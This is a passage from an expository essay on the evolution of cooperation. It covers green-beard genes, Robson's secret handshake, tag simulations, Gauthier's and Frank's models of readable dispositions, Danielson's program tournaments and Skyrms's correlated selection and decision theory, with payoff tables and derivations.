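Stickiness gets a cell into the fruiting body, but it doesn't force the cell to die in the stalk. A second recognition system in the same species shows how cells can exploit this. According to *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (2024), the protein TgrC1 acts as the signal and TgrB1 as its receptor. *Going against the family* describes mutants that lack *rapgapB*, a gene further down the same pathway. They avoid the stalk and leave extra spores, but only when mixed with partners whose signal matches theirs. Losing this one gene made them real mimics, since they evidently still display and recognise the signal and have lost only the altruism.

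Most known green beards are in microbes. Gardner, in *The greenbeard effect*, expects them to be more common in organisms that reproduce asexually, because less genetic shuffling separates the beard from the behaviour. The pattern may also partly reflect the fact that microbes are easier to study, since researchers can switch off single genes in them.

### Robson's secret handshake

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson used an inherited signal to solve a different problem, which is that a population can get stuck on a poor evolutionarily stable strategy when a game has more than one. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2007) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too. Two cooperators earn 3 each, a defector earns 2 whatever its partner does, and a cooperator who meets a defector earns 1. If everyone else defects, a lone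 cooperator earns 1 against the others' 2 and dies out.

Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* describes a mutant that sends a costless signal nobody else is using. It cooperates with partners who send the signal and defects against the rest. It can spread where the lone cooperator could not, because it earns 3 against its own kind and, by defecting as the natives do, earns the same as they do when it meets them. The signal has to be unused because the mutants would cooperate with any natives who already sent it for some other reason, and would earn 1.

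The same mutant can invade defectors in a prisoner's dilemma, but what happens next depends on the game. Skyrms's version of the dilemma differs from the stag hunt only in that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 2. Let s be the share of handshakers and m the share of mimics, who send the signal and always defect.

| Type | Payoff in the stag hunt | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
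|---|---|---|
| Handshaker | 2 + s − m | 2 + s − m |
| Mimic | 2 | 2 + 2s |
| Native defector | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a mimic gains nothing from tricking a handshaker into cooperating, because it earns 2 either way. Handshakers keep spreading as long as they outnumber mimics. When nearly everyone is a handshaker, a mimic still earns 2 while handshakers earn 3. Skyrms notes that the population can then safely lose the signal, since no type does better than a cooperator among cooperators.

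In the prisoner's dilemma, a mimic earns s + m more than a handshaker, whatever the mix of strategies in the population. In a population of handshakers, a mimic earns 4 and the handshakers earn 3. The handshake starts cooperation in both games, but cooperation lasts only in the stag hunt.

*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) takes the dilemma a step further by making the signal slightly costly, an assumption from Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya (2001). Handshakers invade a population of defectors, and defectors who fake the handshake then replace them. Since the signal no longer brings any cooperation, defectors who don't send it do better and take over, which returns the population to its original state.

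Later models based on Robson's idea do without a separate signal. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), an agent's preferences serve as the signal. This makes the handshake relevant to decision procedures too, if partners can detect which procedure an agent follows.

### Simulations with changing tags

Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod seemed to show in 2001 that arbitrary marks could support cooperation among agents with no memory of each other. Each of the 100 agents in their simulation had two numbers, a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. An agent helped a partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowered the agent's score by 0.1 and raised the partner's by 1. Agents met a few random partners per generation, and those with higher scores left more offspring, which usually inherited both numbers. Under the main settings, agents helped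 in roughly three quarters of their meetings.

Cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. A cluster of agents with similar tags would grow by helping one another. Then agents with a nearby tag and a lower tolerance would appear, receive the cluster's help and give less back. Helping would decline until the newcomers formed a cluster of their own.

Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out in 2002 that the simulation forced every agent to help partners with exactly its own tag, because tolerance could not go below zero and two identical tags differ by zero. Even the worst freeloaders therefore helped their own copies, and there were no true mimics, which would carry the popular tag and refuse everyone. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse partners with identical tags, cooperation collapsed. This seems to refute the claim that tags alone are enough. The original simulation supports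 the narrower claim that cooperation can last if something already guarantees that agents with the same tag help each other.

Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen (2006) dropped that guarantee and still got cooperation. In their model, beards come in many colours, offspring tend to stay near their parents, and separate genes control colour and altruism. Altruists help neighbours of their own colour. Altruism persisted when the two genes were loosely linked, but when they were always inherited together, the dynamics were unstable and altruism disappeared.

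A loose link between colour and altruism makes mimics easier to produce, but it also lets altruists appear in new colours. Suppose red altruists are doing well. Red mimics appear among them and multiply, until red is no longer a good guide to who helps. Meanwhile, a few blue altruists have appeared. Because blue is rare, a blue neighbour is probably a close relative with the same altruistic gene. Blue then spreads until blue mimics multiply too. Altruism survives because altruists of a new colour can spread as the old colour becomes unreliable.

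Gardner and West deny that this is a green beard. They argue that when mark and behaviour have separate genes, a shared colour matters because it indicates shared ancestry, which makes this ordinary kin recognition. In their view, the model instead explains why recognition by marks doesn't eliminate the variety of marks it depends on. Bearers of common marks find more helpers, so common marks should become even more common, but mutation keeps supplying new ones. They are right about the mechanism, and it limits how widely the result applies. If agents scattered at random, a rare colour would be weak evidence of kinship after the first few generations, and mimics could spread more easily.

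A recent simulation lets the meaning of the marks evolve as well. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave 1,800 agents a choice of 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherited its tendency to send each signal and a rule for whether to cooperate on seeing it. The results differed between the two games tested, as Robson's handshake would lead us to expect. In a stag hunt with random pairing, cooperation became nearly universal and the population settled on a few low-cost signals. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperation survived but defection remained more common, and typically one agent in a meeting cooperated while the other exploited it. When a signal attracted cooperation, it spread, drew exploiters and was then replaced by others.

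Placing the agents on a grid, where they met and reproduced among neighbours, raised cooperation in the dilemma. A simplified mathematical version that treated signals and responses as independent could not sustain cooperation in that game. Abolhasani and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on temporary correlations between signals and responses, which arise because a new signal is rare and its senders tend to share an ancestor and a way of responding.

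### What forging the mark must cost

The three-type example shows how expensive a forgery has to be. Suppose that mimics pay an extra cost k to produce the mark, which bearers don't pay. A mimic's advantage over a bearer is then

c(g + m) − k.

If the cost of faking the mark, k, is greater than the cost of helping, c, the mimics' advantage is negative in every population, and they cannot spread at the bearers' expense. If k is smaller than c, mimics start to gain on bearers once the share of agents with the mark exceeds k/c. With a helping cost of 1 and a forgery cost of 0.4, this happens at 40%, so a mark that is moderately hard to fake keeps mimics from spreading only while it is rare.

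A mark that lowers every carrier's payoff by the same amount gives no such protection. It doesn't change the payoff difference between mimics and genuine bearers, and it lowers both groups' payoffs relative to defectors without the mark. The signals in Abolhasani and colleagues' simulation were of this kind, which helps to explain why even those that lowered payoffs the most did not stay honest in the prisoner's dilemma.

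The alternative is a mark that an agent cannot have without the disposition it signals. *FLO1* comes close, because the protein that identifies a cell is also its contribution to the clump. A program's source code might be such a mark for its decision procedure, if partners can read it and be sure that it is the code being run. The slime mould mutants show how such a mark can fail when it guarantees only part of the behaviour that others rely on.

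Theories of cooperation that rely on visible marks must therefore explain why mimics do not arise. Gardner and West object that several models of human cooperation leave this out. One of their examples is the economist Robert Frank's 1987 model, in which cooperators differ from cheats in some observable characteristic.

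## Gauthier and Frank in the 1980s: dispositions that others can partly read

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank applied an idea similar to the green beard to people, whose character shows imperfectly in how they look and behave. If others can partly read someone's character, that person may do better by being the sort who keeps promises.

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) set out to answer the Foole in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who accepts that making agreements is rational but sees no reason to keep one when he would gain more by breaking it. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with partners it takes to be like itself, even when it would gain more by cheating. It treats everyone else as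 a straightforward maximiser would.

Constrained maximisation is more than concern for one's reputation. If two players meet a known number of times, either type may return cooperation for cooperation in the early rounds. Only a constrained maximiser will still cooperate in the last round, when no future cooperation is at stake.

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that Gauthier's first version of the argument assumed the two types could always recognise each other. In the 1986 book, Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

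### Gauthier's condition

Suppose an agent gets 1 for cheating a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Agents meet in random pairs, and r is the share of constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that it misjudges its partner, its partner judges it correctly, and it gets cheated. Otherwise, both defect.

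Everyone therefore starts from 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 whenever it manages to cooperate and loses 1/3 whenever a partner cheats it. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it cheats someone. Their average payoffs are:

- constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

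The last two columns of the table give average payoffs when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so that p/q is 4.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximiser's payoff | Straightforward maximiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
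| nearly 100% | 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

If the better-paid type multiplies, constrained maximisers take over when they start above one third of the population and die out when they start below it. Each type does better when it is common, unlike in the Hawk-Dove game. Gauthier's condition therefore explains how a population of constrained maximisers could resist cheats, but not how the first few could have spread among cheats.

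Constrained maximisers could spread from any starting share if q were zero, as green-beard bearers do before mimics appear. They could also spread if they tended to meet each other. With the same p and q, a rare constrained maximiser does better than the cheats around it if more than 20% of its partners are constrained maximisers too.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used for the two copies of a program, p/q must exceed 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). In an evenly divided population, this threshold is 2.5 instead of 3.

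Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument fits only a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. He argues that if two rational actors face each other and both choose a disposition, they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show what rational people would choose. It matters less for the evolutionary question, because selection acts on populations of agents with inherited rules.

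The calculation is also limited to pairs. A constrained maximiser can cooperate with one partner and defect against the next, but a taxpayer cannot pay for only the honest citizens' share of a road.

### Seeming constrained without being so

An agent would apparently do best by looking constrained and cheating anyway. In an evenly divided population with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages 0.43, while a single cheat that passed for constrained as often as real constrained maximisers do would average 0.60.

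If all the cheats were this convincing, q would equal p and the ratio p/q would be 1. Gauthier's condition requires a ratio above 2 even when nearly everyone is constrained, so it would fail at every value of r. It would fail even if cheats deceived constrained maximisers only half as often as constrained maximisers recognised each other.

Gauthier replies that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at judging others, and that as they improve, the payoff from constraint rises. But cheats also have reason to become better at hiding. If q changes by 0.03, each constrained maximiser's average payoff changes by 0.01 × (1 − r) and each cheat's by 0.02 × r, so cheats have more at stake whenever r is above one third. When 90% of the population is constrained, cheats have 18 times as much at stake, and constrained maximisers gain little from vigilance because they rarely meet a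 cheat.

### Frank's model: paying to inspect a partner

Vigilance takes effort in Robert Frank's model in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). Economists usually take people's tastes as given, but Frank asks which tastes would emerge if tastes survived only when they benefited the people who had them. His example is a tendency to blush. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where trust matters, being known to blush can be a great advantage. Frank is concerned with problems that people can solve only by committing themselves to do something that will later seem unattractive.

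In the model, cooperators can give up part of their payoff to inspect potential partners, whose outward signs are an imperfect guide to their character. To simplify, suppose at first that inspection is perfect. Two cooperators who meet earn 4 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat meets a trusting cooperator, the cheat earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0. Inspection lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1 but ensures that it finds another cooperator, so it earns 3. If it instead trusts whoever it meets, it earns 4h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population.

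| Share of cooperators (h) | Cooperator who trusts | Cooperator who inspects | Better choice | Cheat's payoff if cooperators make that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3 | inspect | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3 | inspect | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3 | trust | 5.2 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 3 | trust | 5.8 |

Below 75%, cooperators inspect and deal only with each other. Cheats can then deal only with other cheats, and they earn 2 while cooperators earn 3, so cooperators increase. Above 75%, inspecting would lower cooperators' average payoff, so they stop inspecting. Cheats then earn 2 more than cooperators do, and they increase. The population therefore settles at three quarters cooperators and one quarter cheats.

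If inspection is noisy, so that one cheat in ten passes as a cooperator, it is worth slightly less. Cooperators then stop inspecting sooner, and the population settles at about 71% cooperators. If more than 36% of cheats can pass, inspection is not worthwhile at any mixture, and cooperation collapses. The mixture can therefore survive some successful mimicry, but only if cheats don't get much better at it. An involuntary sign such as a blush helps because people cannot easily suppress it, but this doesn't explain why cheats who never blush wouldn't evolve.

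Deducting a fixed amount for finding a cooperator also understates how hard the search is when cooperators are rare. Suppose instead that an agent loses 0.75 for each partner it inspects, again without errors. It has to inspect 1/h partners on average to find a cooperator. The population still settles at 75% cooperators if it starts with more than 37.5%. Below that, searching reduces cooperators' payoff to less than the 2 that cheats get from each other, and the cooperators die out. Frank's cooperators, like Gauthier's, then survive only if there are enough of them at the start.

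### Danielson's tournaments of programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson wrote constrained agents as computer programs and tested them in tournaments. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. His "moral robots" did better than their amoral competitors. The programs could read each other's strategies, so these results apply to fully transparent agents, for whom p is 1 and q is 0.

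Even under transparency, it is hard to write a program that cooperates only with cooperators. The program has to predict its partner's choice, and if the partner is trying to do the same, neither may ever reach a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Danielson wrote an approximation of Gauthier's constrained maximiser that cooperates with its own copies, but it cannot complete a game with some other programs.

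Danielson then found an agent that does better than Gauthier's conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with a partner who would cooperate in return but would otherwise defect, so it exploits partners who cooperate unconditionally. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains.

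The table below gives the row player's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The last column gives the row player's average payoff in a population with equal numbers of each type.

| Agent | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Average |
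|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Gauthier answered that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". Danielson gave an evolutionary reply, which Philipps recounts, that conditional cooperators support unconditional ones, whom defectors exploit, so a society of Gauthier's agents indirectly helps sustain defectors.

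The payoffs in the table support this. In a population of conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators also earn 2, so their share can grow by neutral drift. A rare defector earns 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each conditional cooperator, so it can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this drift because unconditional cooperators earn nothing from them and disappear.

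Philipps compares the strategy to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He writes that applying it to people would mean eliminating the careless to deprive profiteers of their income, and he concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. His objection is a good reason not to call the winning program moral, but it doesn't make the program any less successful.

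The reciprocal cooperator's success depends, however, on having unconditional cooperators to exploit. Once they have gone, reciprocal and conditional cooperators both earn 2 in every meeting, and their shares drift. Selection then no longer favours Danielson's agent over Gauthier's, unless mutation or migration supplies more unconditional cooperators. Philipps adds that the successful players in Chicken are soft with tough opponents but tough with soft ones.

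### A profitable disposition and a rational act

Gauthier wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational, as well as profitable for the kind of agent that keeps them. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because having it gives an agent the best results it can realistically get. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it by cooperating with similar agents.

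Parfit (1984) had already argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the second step doesn't obviously follow from the first. He imagines a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is irrational. By the same reasoning, it could be rational to become a constrained maximiser but irrational to act like one.

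Another of Parfit's examples is closer to Gauthier's problem. A driver whose car has broken down in the desert offers a stranger a reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The driver cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or a change in his voice always gives him away. If he would refuse to pay once home, the stranger will see this and leave him in the desert. To get the lift, he needs to be someone who would pay, even though paying will gain him nothing once he is home.

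Gauthier replies by changing what it means for an act to be rational. In his view, an agent should maximise when it chooses its disposition, and an act is rational if it expresses a disposition chosen this way. The driver should pay because his disposition to pay got him home. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, also argues that some acts are rational even though they do not maximise the agent's utility. Gauthier later stopped describing rational agents as constrained maximisers, but he still held that it can be rational to take less than one could get.

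This defence will not persuade someone who thinks only the consequences of the act itself matter, because they can agree with everything Gauthier says about dispositions and still ask what the driver gains by paying now. As in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT agents would keep the money at this point, while FDT and precommitted agents would pay. Gauthier's constrained maximiser is closest to a precommitted agent, because it acquired its disposition in advance.

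Cooperation can sometimes pay even for agents who judge each act by its own consequences. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who believe that changing their own strategy may change what others do. *Translucent Players* (2016) applies this idea to social dilemmas, where players believe that others can see their intentions with some probability α. If a partner cooperates unless it detects an intention to cheat, then with Gauthier's payoffs cheating is worth (1 − α) × 1 + α × 1/3. This is less than the 2/3 from cooperating if α is above one half, so even a straightforward maximiser would cooperate. But this works only while the partner can still respond, so it would not help Parfit's driver, who has already been given the lift.

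An evolutionary account can leave open whether paying is rational. If strangers can read stranded drivers well enough, those who would pay get home more often, and they leave more descendants if paying the reward harms them less than being stranded would. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests that such situations shaped human minds, which can therefore treat an act as worth doing even when it can no longer bring any benefit. People experience these acts as things they "should" do. This is a plausible account of what moral feelings might be for, but like Gauthier's and Frank's models, it assumes that others could usually tell who would pay.

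A driver who sincerely promises to pay, but accepts Parfit's argument once he gets home, would have looked honest to the stranger. If this way of reasoning is heritable, it can spread just as a mimic does. Strangers can protect themselves only if they can tell whether a driver's intention is sincere and whether it will last.

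## Skyrms in 1994: correlated selection and the evidential formula

Siblings who help each other, green-beard bearers and constrained maximisers can all spread because they get more help from their own kind than other types do. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1994) uses a single formula for such cases, whether the correlation between partners' types comes from kinship, staying near one's birthplace or detecting a partner's type. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the same formula to rate acts, so evolution may appear to support EDT.

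### Savage's average and Jeffrey's average

The statistician L. J. Savage published his account of expected utility in 1954. An agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and those probabilities stay the same whichever act it is considering. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced them with the probability of each state given the act. For an act A,

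- Savage's expected utility is the sum of P(S) × u(A, S) over all states S;
- Jeffrey's expected utility is the sum of P(S | A) × u(A, S) over all states S.

EDT uses Jeffrey's version of expected utility, while CDT's version is closer to Savage's. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that David Lewis's version of CDT keeps unconditional probabilities but defines the states to include every relevant causal relationship.

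Skyrms replaced states with types of partner and utility with fitness. Under random pairing, every type has the same chance of meeting a given type of partner, so a type's average fitness has Savage's form. Under correlated pairing, those chances depend on one's own type, and average fitness has Jeffrey's form.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 0.9 each and two defectors earn 0.6 each. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, since it gains 0.1 against a cooperator and 0.6 against a defector. But suppose that an agent's partner acts as it does nine times in ten. Then

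- cooperating scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81;
- defecting scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

These are the values an EDT agent assigns to the two acts and also the average payoffs of the two types in a population, so cooperators multiply faster.

A population can match these numbers only when it is evenly divided. Skyrms pointed out in 2002 that the share of cooperators times their chance of meeting a defector must equal the share of defectors times their chance of meeting a cooperator, because both products measure how often the two types meet. If 90% of agents are cooperators and each meets a defector one time in ten, defectors must meet cooperators nine times in ten, which is random pairing. This restriction doesn't apply to a deliberating agent's probabilities, because they concern a single partner.

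To follow the population as it changes, we can assume that a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator always exceeds a defector's by the same amount. This difference is the r of Hamilton's rule, and it is 0.8 in the evenly divided population.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator, random pairing | Defector, random pairing | Cooperator, r = 0.8 | Defector, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
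| 50% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

With this much correlation, cooperators take over from any starting share. The example illustrates one of the two results Skyrms states, that selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy. Akin's theorem that such strategies disappear holds only for random pairing. In this game, cooperation takes over from any start if r is above 2/3 and dies out if r is below 1/4. In between, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.

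Correlation can also favour harmful behaviour if agents meet their own type less often than they would by chance. Suppose spiteful agents make up half the population, and each gives up 1 unit of payoff to make its partner lose 3. If they meet each other a quarter of the time and everyone else meets them three quarters of the time, a spiteful agent loses 1.75 on average and the others lose 2.25. Spite then becomes more common, although everyone would be better off without it.

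### Perfect correlation and efficient strategies

Skyrms's other result concerns perfect correlation, where agents meet only their own type. He calls a strategy strictly efficient if it earns more against itself than any other strategy does against itself. Under perfect correlation, selection must favour such a strategy if it is present at the start.

Each type's fitness is now fixed at its payoff against itself, so the type with the highest such payoff grows fastest whatever the population's mix. In the dilemma above, cooperators always earn 0.9 and defectors 0.6, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows by half each generation. Starting from 1% of the population, cooperators pass 50% in twelve generations and 99% in twenty-three.

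Strict efficiency in this sense doesn't guarantee the best outcome for the population. Suppose two A players earn 3 each, two B players earn 2 each, and a mixed pair earns 5 each because the two do different jobs. Perfect correlation leads to a population of A players who all earn 3, while random pairing leads to a mixture with 60% A players, in which everyone averages 3.8.

### Adaptive ratifiability

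Correlation also undermines the usual test for whether a population can resist newcomers. Maynard Smith and Price's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes that a rare mutant almost always meets residents. By that test, defection is stable in Skyrms's dilemma, because a cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the defectors earn 0.6. But if r is 0.8, rare cooperators mostly meet each other, earn 0.72 and invade.

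Skyrms found a replacement in Jeffrey's later work. Jeffrey proposed in the second edition of his book (1983) that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that an agent that has decided on an act should still rate it at least as highly as any alternative. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable but taking one is not. An agent that has decided to take one box expects the million to be there, so it also expects to get 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

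In Skyrms's evolutionary version, a nearly unanimous population takes the place of an agent that has made up its mind. A strategy is adaptively ratifiable if it has a higher payoff than the population average in every mixed population close enough to unanimity, with each type's payoff calculated from the partners it actually meets. Selection then returns the population to that strategy after a small disturbance. Under random pairing, the definition agrees with the older one.

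Jeffrey's test rules out cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but Skyrms's test can allow it. An agent that has decided to cooperate would expect to gain by defecting at the last moment, because it expects its partner to cooperate anyway. A mutant defector gets no such advantage if defectors usually meet other defectors. With r at 0.8, rare defectors earn 0.68 among cooperators who earn 0.90, so cooperation is adaptively ratifiable.

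### Detection and neighbours

In Skyrms's detection model, the amount of correlation changes with the population. Agents first pair at random. If two cooperators meet, they recognise each other and play. Everyone else returns to the pool, pairs at random again, and has to play.

Let x be the share of cooperators. A fraction x of them find each other in the first round, which leaves x(1 − x) cooperators and 1 − x defectors. Cooperators therefore make up x/(1 + x) of the second pool, and this is a defector's chance of playing one. A cooperator has two chances to find another, so its probability is x + (1 − x) × x/(1 + x) = 2x/(1 + x). The average payoffs are

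- cooperator: 1.8x/(1 + x)
- defector: (x + 0.6)/(1 + x)

These are equal when x is 75%.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| nearly 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Cooperation and defection are both adaptively ratifiable here. Cooperators take over if they make up more than 75% of the population and die out if they make up less. When cooperators are rare, a second chance to pair hardly helps them find each other. When defectors are rare, almost everyone in the second pool is either a defector or a cooperator that first met one, so a defector meets another defector half the time. Gauthier's constrained maximisers face a similar threshold.

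Skyrms also considered agents along a line who interact only with their neighbours. Defectors survive at the edges. To see why, suppose that a stretch of cooperators adjoins a stretch of defectors, and that each agent's score is its average payoff against its two neighbours. A defector scores 0.8 at the border and 0.6 when surrounded by defectors, while a cooperator scores only 0.45 at the border and 0.9 when surrounded by cooperators.

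If each agent copies the highest scorer among itself and its two neighbours, the border between cooperators and defectors doesn't move. The cooperator at the border copies the cooperator behind it, who outscores the defector in front. The defector at the border keeps defecting because neither neighbour outscores it. A lone defector among cooperators scores 1 and converts both its neighbours, but the group of three then stops growing, so defectors can persist without taking over.

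### Why deliberation may need a different theory

Skyrms did not conclude that rational agents should follow Jeffrey's formula. He held that correlation calls for different theories in evolution and in deliberation.

One reason is that the probabilities mean different things. In a population, the chance that a cooperator meets another cooperator is a frequency of meetings, which a defender of CDT can accept without changing their view. When cooperators score 0.81 and defectors 0.64, a cooperator that defected against its existing partner would still gain 0.15 on average. Selection favours cooperators anyway because it compares agents who have different partners.

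A deliberating agent's beliefs include the correlation, and thinking about the choice can change those beliefs. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey used this to defend EDT against the charge that it ignores causes. They argued that whatever makes a rational agent predictable must work through its beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows these, its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle", after an imagined tickle that would tell the agent whether the money was there. An EDT agent with a fully informative metatickle takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

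Skyrms showed that deliberation might stop before reaching that point. In his model, an EDT agent becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better, and the correlation between act and prediction weakens as the agent becomes surer of its choice. An undecided agent leans towards one box because the correlation is strong at first. With prizes of a million and a thousand dollars, the two acts look equally good once taking one box makes the million only 0.1 percentage points more likely. Deliberation stops there, with the agent almost sure to take one box.

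Huttegger drops one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds plausible models in which the agent ends up taking both boxes. In his account, EDT and CDT still conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. This narrows the dispute considerably, but it depends on an idealised agent that can think for as long as it likes. Inherited cooperation doesn't depend on self-knowledge, because cooperators with r at 0.8 keep meeting other cooperators whatever any of them thinks.

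The philosopher Elliott Sober draws a similar contrast in *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, between the changeable behaviour that deliberation produces and the more fixed, instinctive behaviour that selection produces. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), he criticises what he calls the heuristic of personification, the habit of predicting which trait will evolve by asking what a rational agent would choose if it wanted to maximise its fitness.

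The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one of Sober's counterexamples to the heuristic. An agent that never chooses a dominated act will defect, but selection can favour cooperation if cooperators are sufficiently more likely than defectors to meet cooperators. Sober made his conclusion conditional on the dominance principle because he knew that Newcomb's problem had led some theorists to reject it. If the imagined agent follows EDT and knows the pairing frequencies, it cooperates and the heuristic gives the right answer. His example therefore shows that the heuristic fails for agents who respect dominance, but not that rational agents must respect it.

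### A causal version of the same rule

The heuristic can also be repaired without EDT by changing what the imagined agent wants. Suppose that helping a sibling lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the sibling's by 3, and that r is one half. For an EDT agent that cares only about its own fitness, relatedness affects the probabilities. If it helps, the probability that its sibling helps is higher by one half, which is worth 1.5, so it expects a net gain of 0.5. For a CDT agent that values its sibling's fitness at half its own, relatedness is part of the goals. This agent ignores the evidence about its sibling's behavior but counts half of the 3 it gives, so it also expects a net gain of 0.5.

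*Hamilton meets causal decision theory* (Martens, 2019) develops this parallel. Biologists usually regard inclusive fitness and the direct fitness approach, which resembles neighbour-modulated fitness, as two ways to represent the same causal process. Martens argues that the causal meaning of the direct approach is ambiguous and that only inclusive fitness separates the relevant causes properly. In his analogy, inclusive fitness has the structure of the form of CDT that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972.

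If he is right, we cannot infer from the evidential form of Skyrms's formula that selection supports EDT. In the sibling example, the result is equally consistent with CDT agents who have less selfish goals.

The causal version is less general, however, because it needs additive payoffs. Skyrms's dilemma lacks them, since cooperating with a cooperator lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.9, while cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 0.6 and raises its partner's by 0.4. If r is 0.8, a CDT agent that weights its partner's fitness at 0.8 of its own gains 0.62 by cooperating in the first case and loses 0.28 in the second. If it takes the share of cooperators in the population as the chance that its partner will cooperate, it defects whenever that share is below about 31%, even though selection with r at 0.8 still favours cooperators there.

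Okasha and Martens, in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, look for goals that would fit evolved behaviour in two-player games. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, applies their method to other interactions and concludes that there is probably no general quantity that evolved individuals act as if they were maximising.

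Birch observes in *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness* that inclusive fitness also requires the actor to control the effects credited to it. In another paper, Birch (2019) concedes that such causal assumptions make inclusive fitness less than ideal for predicting which genes will spread. Skyrms's formula needs only payoffs and pairing frequencies.

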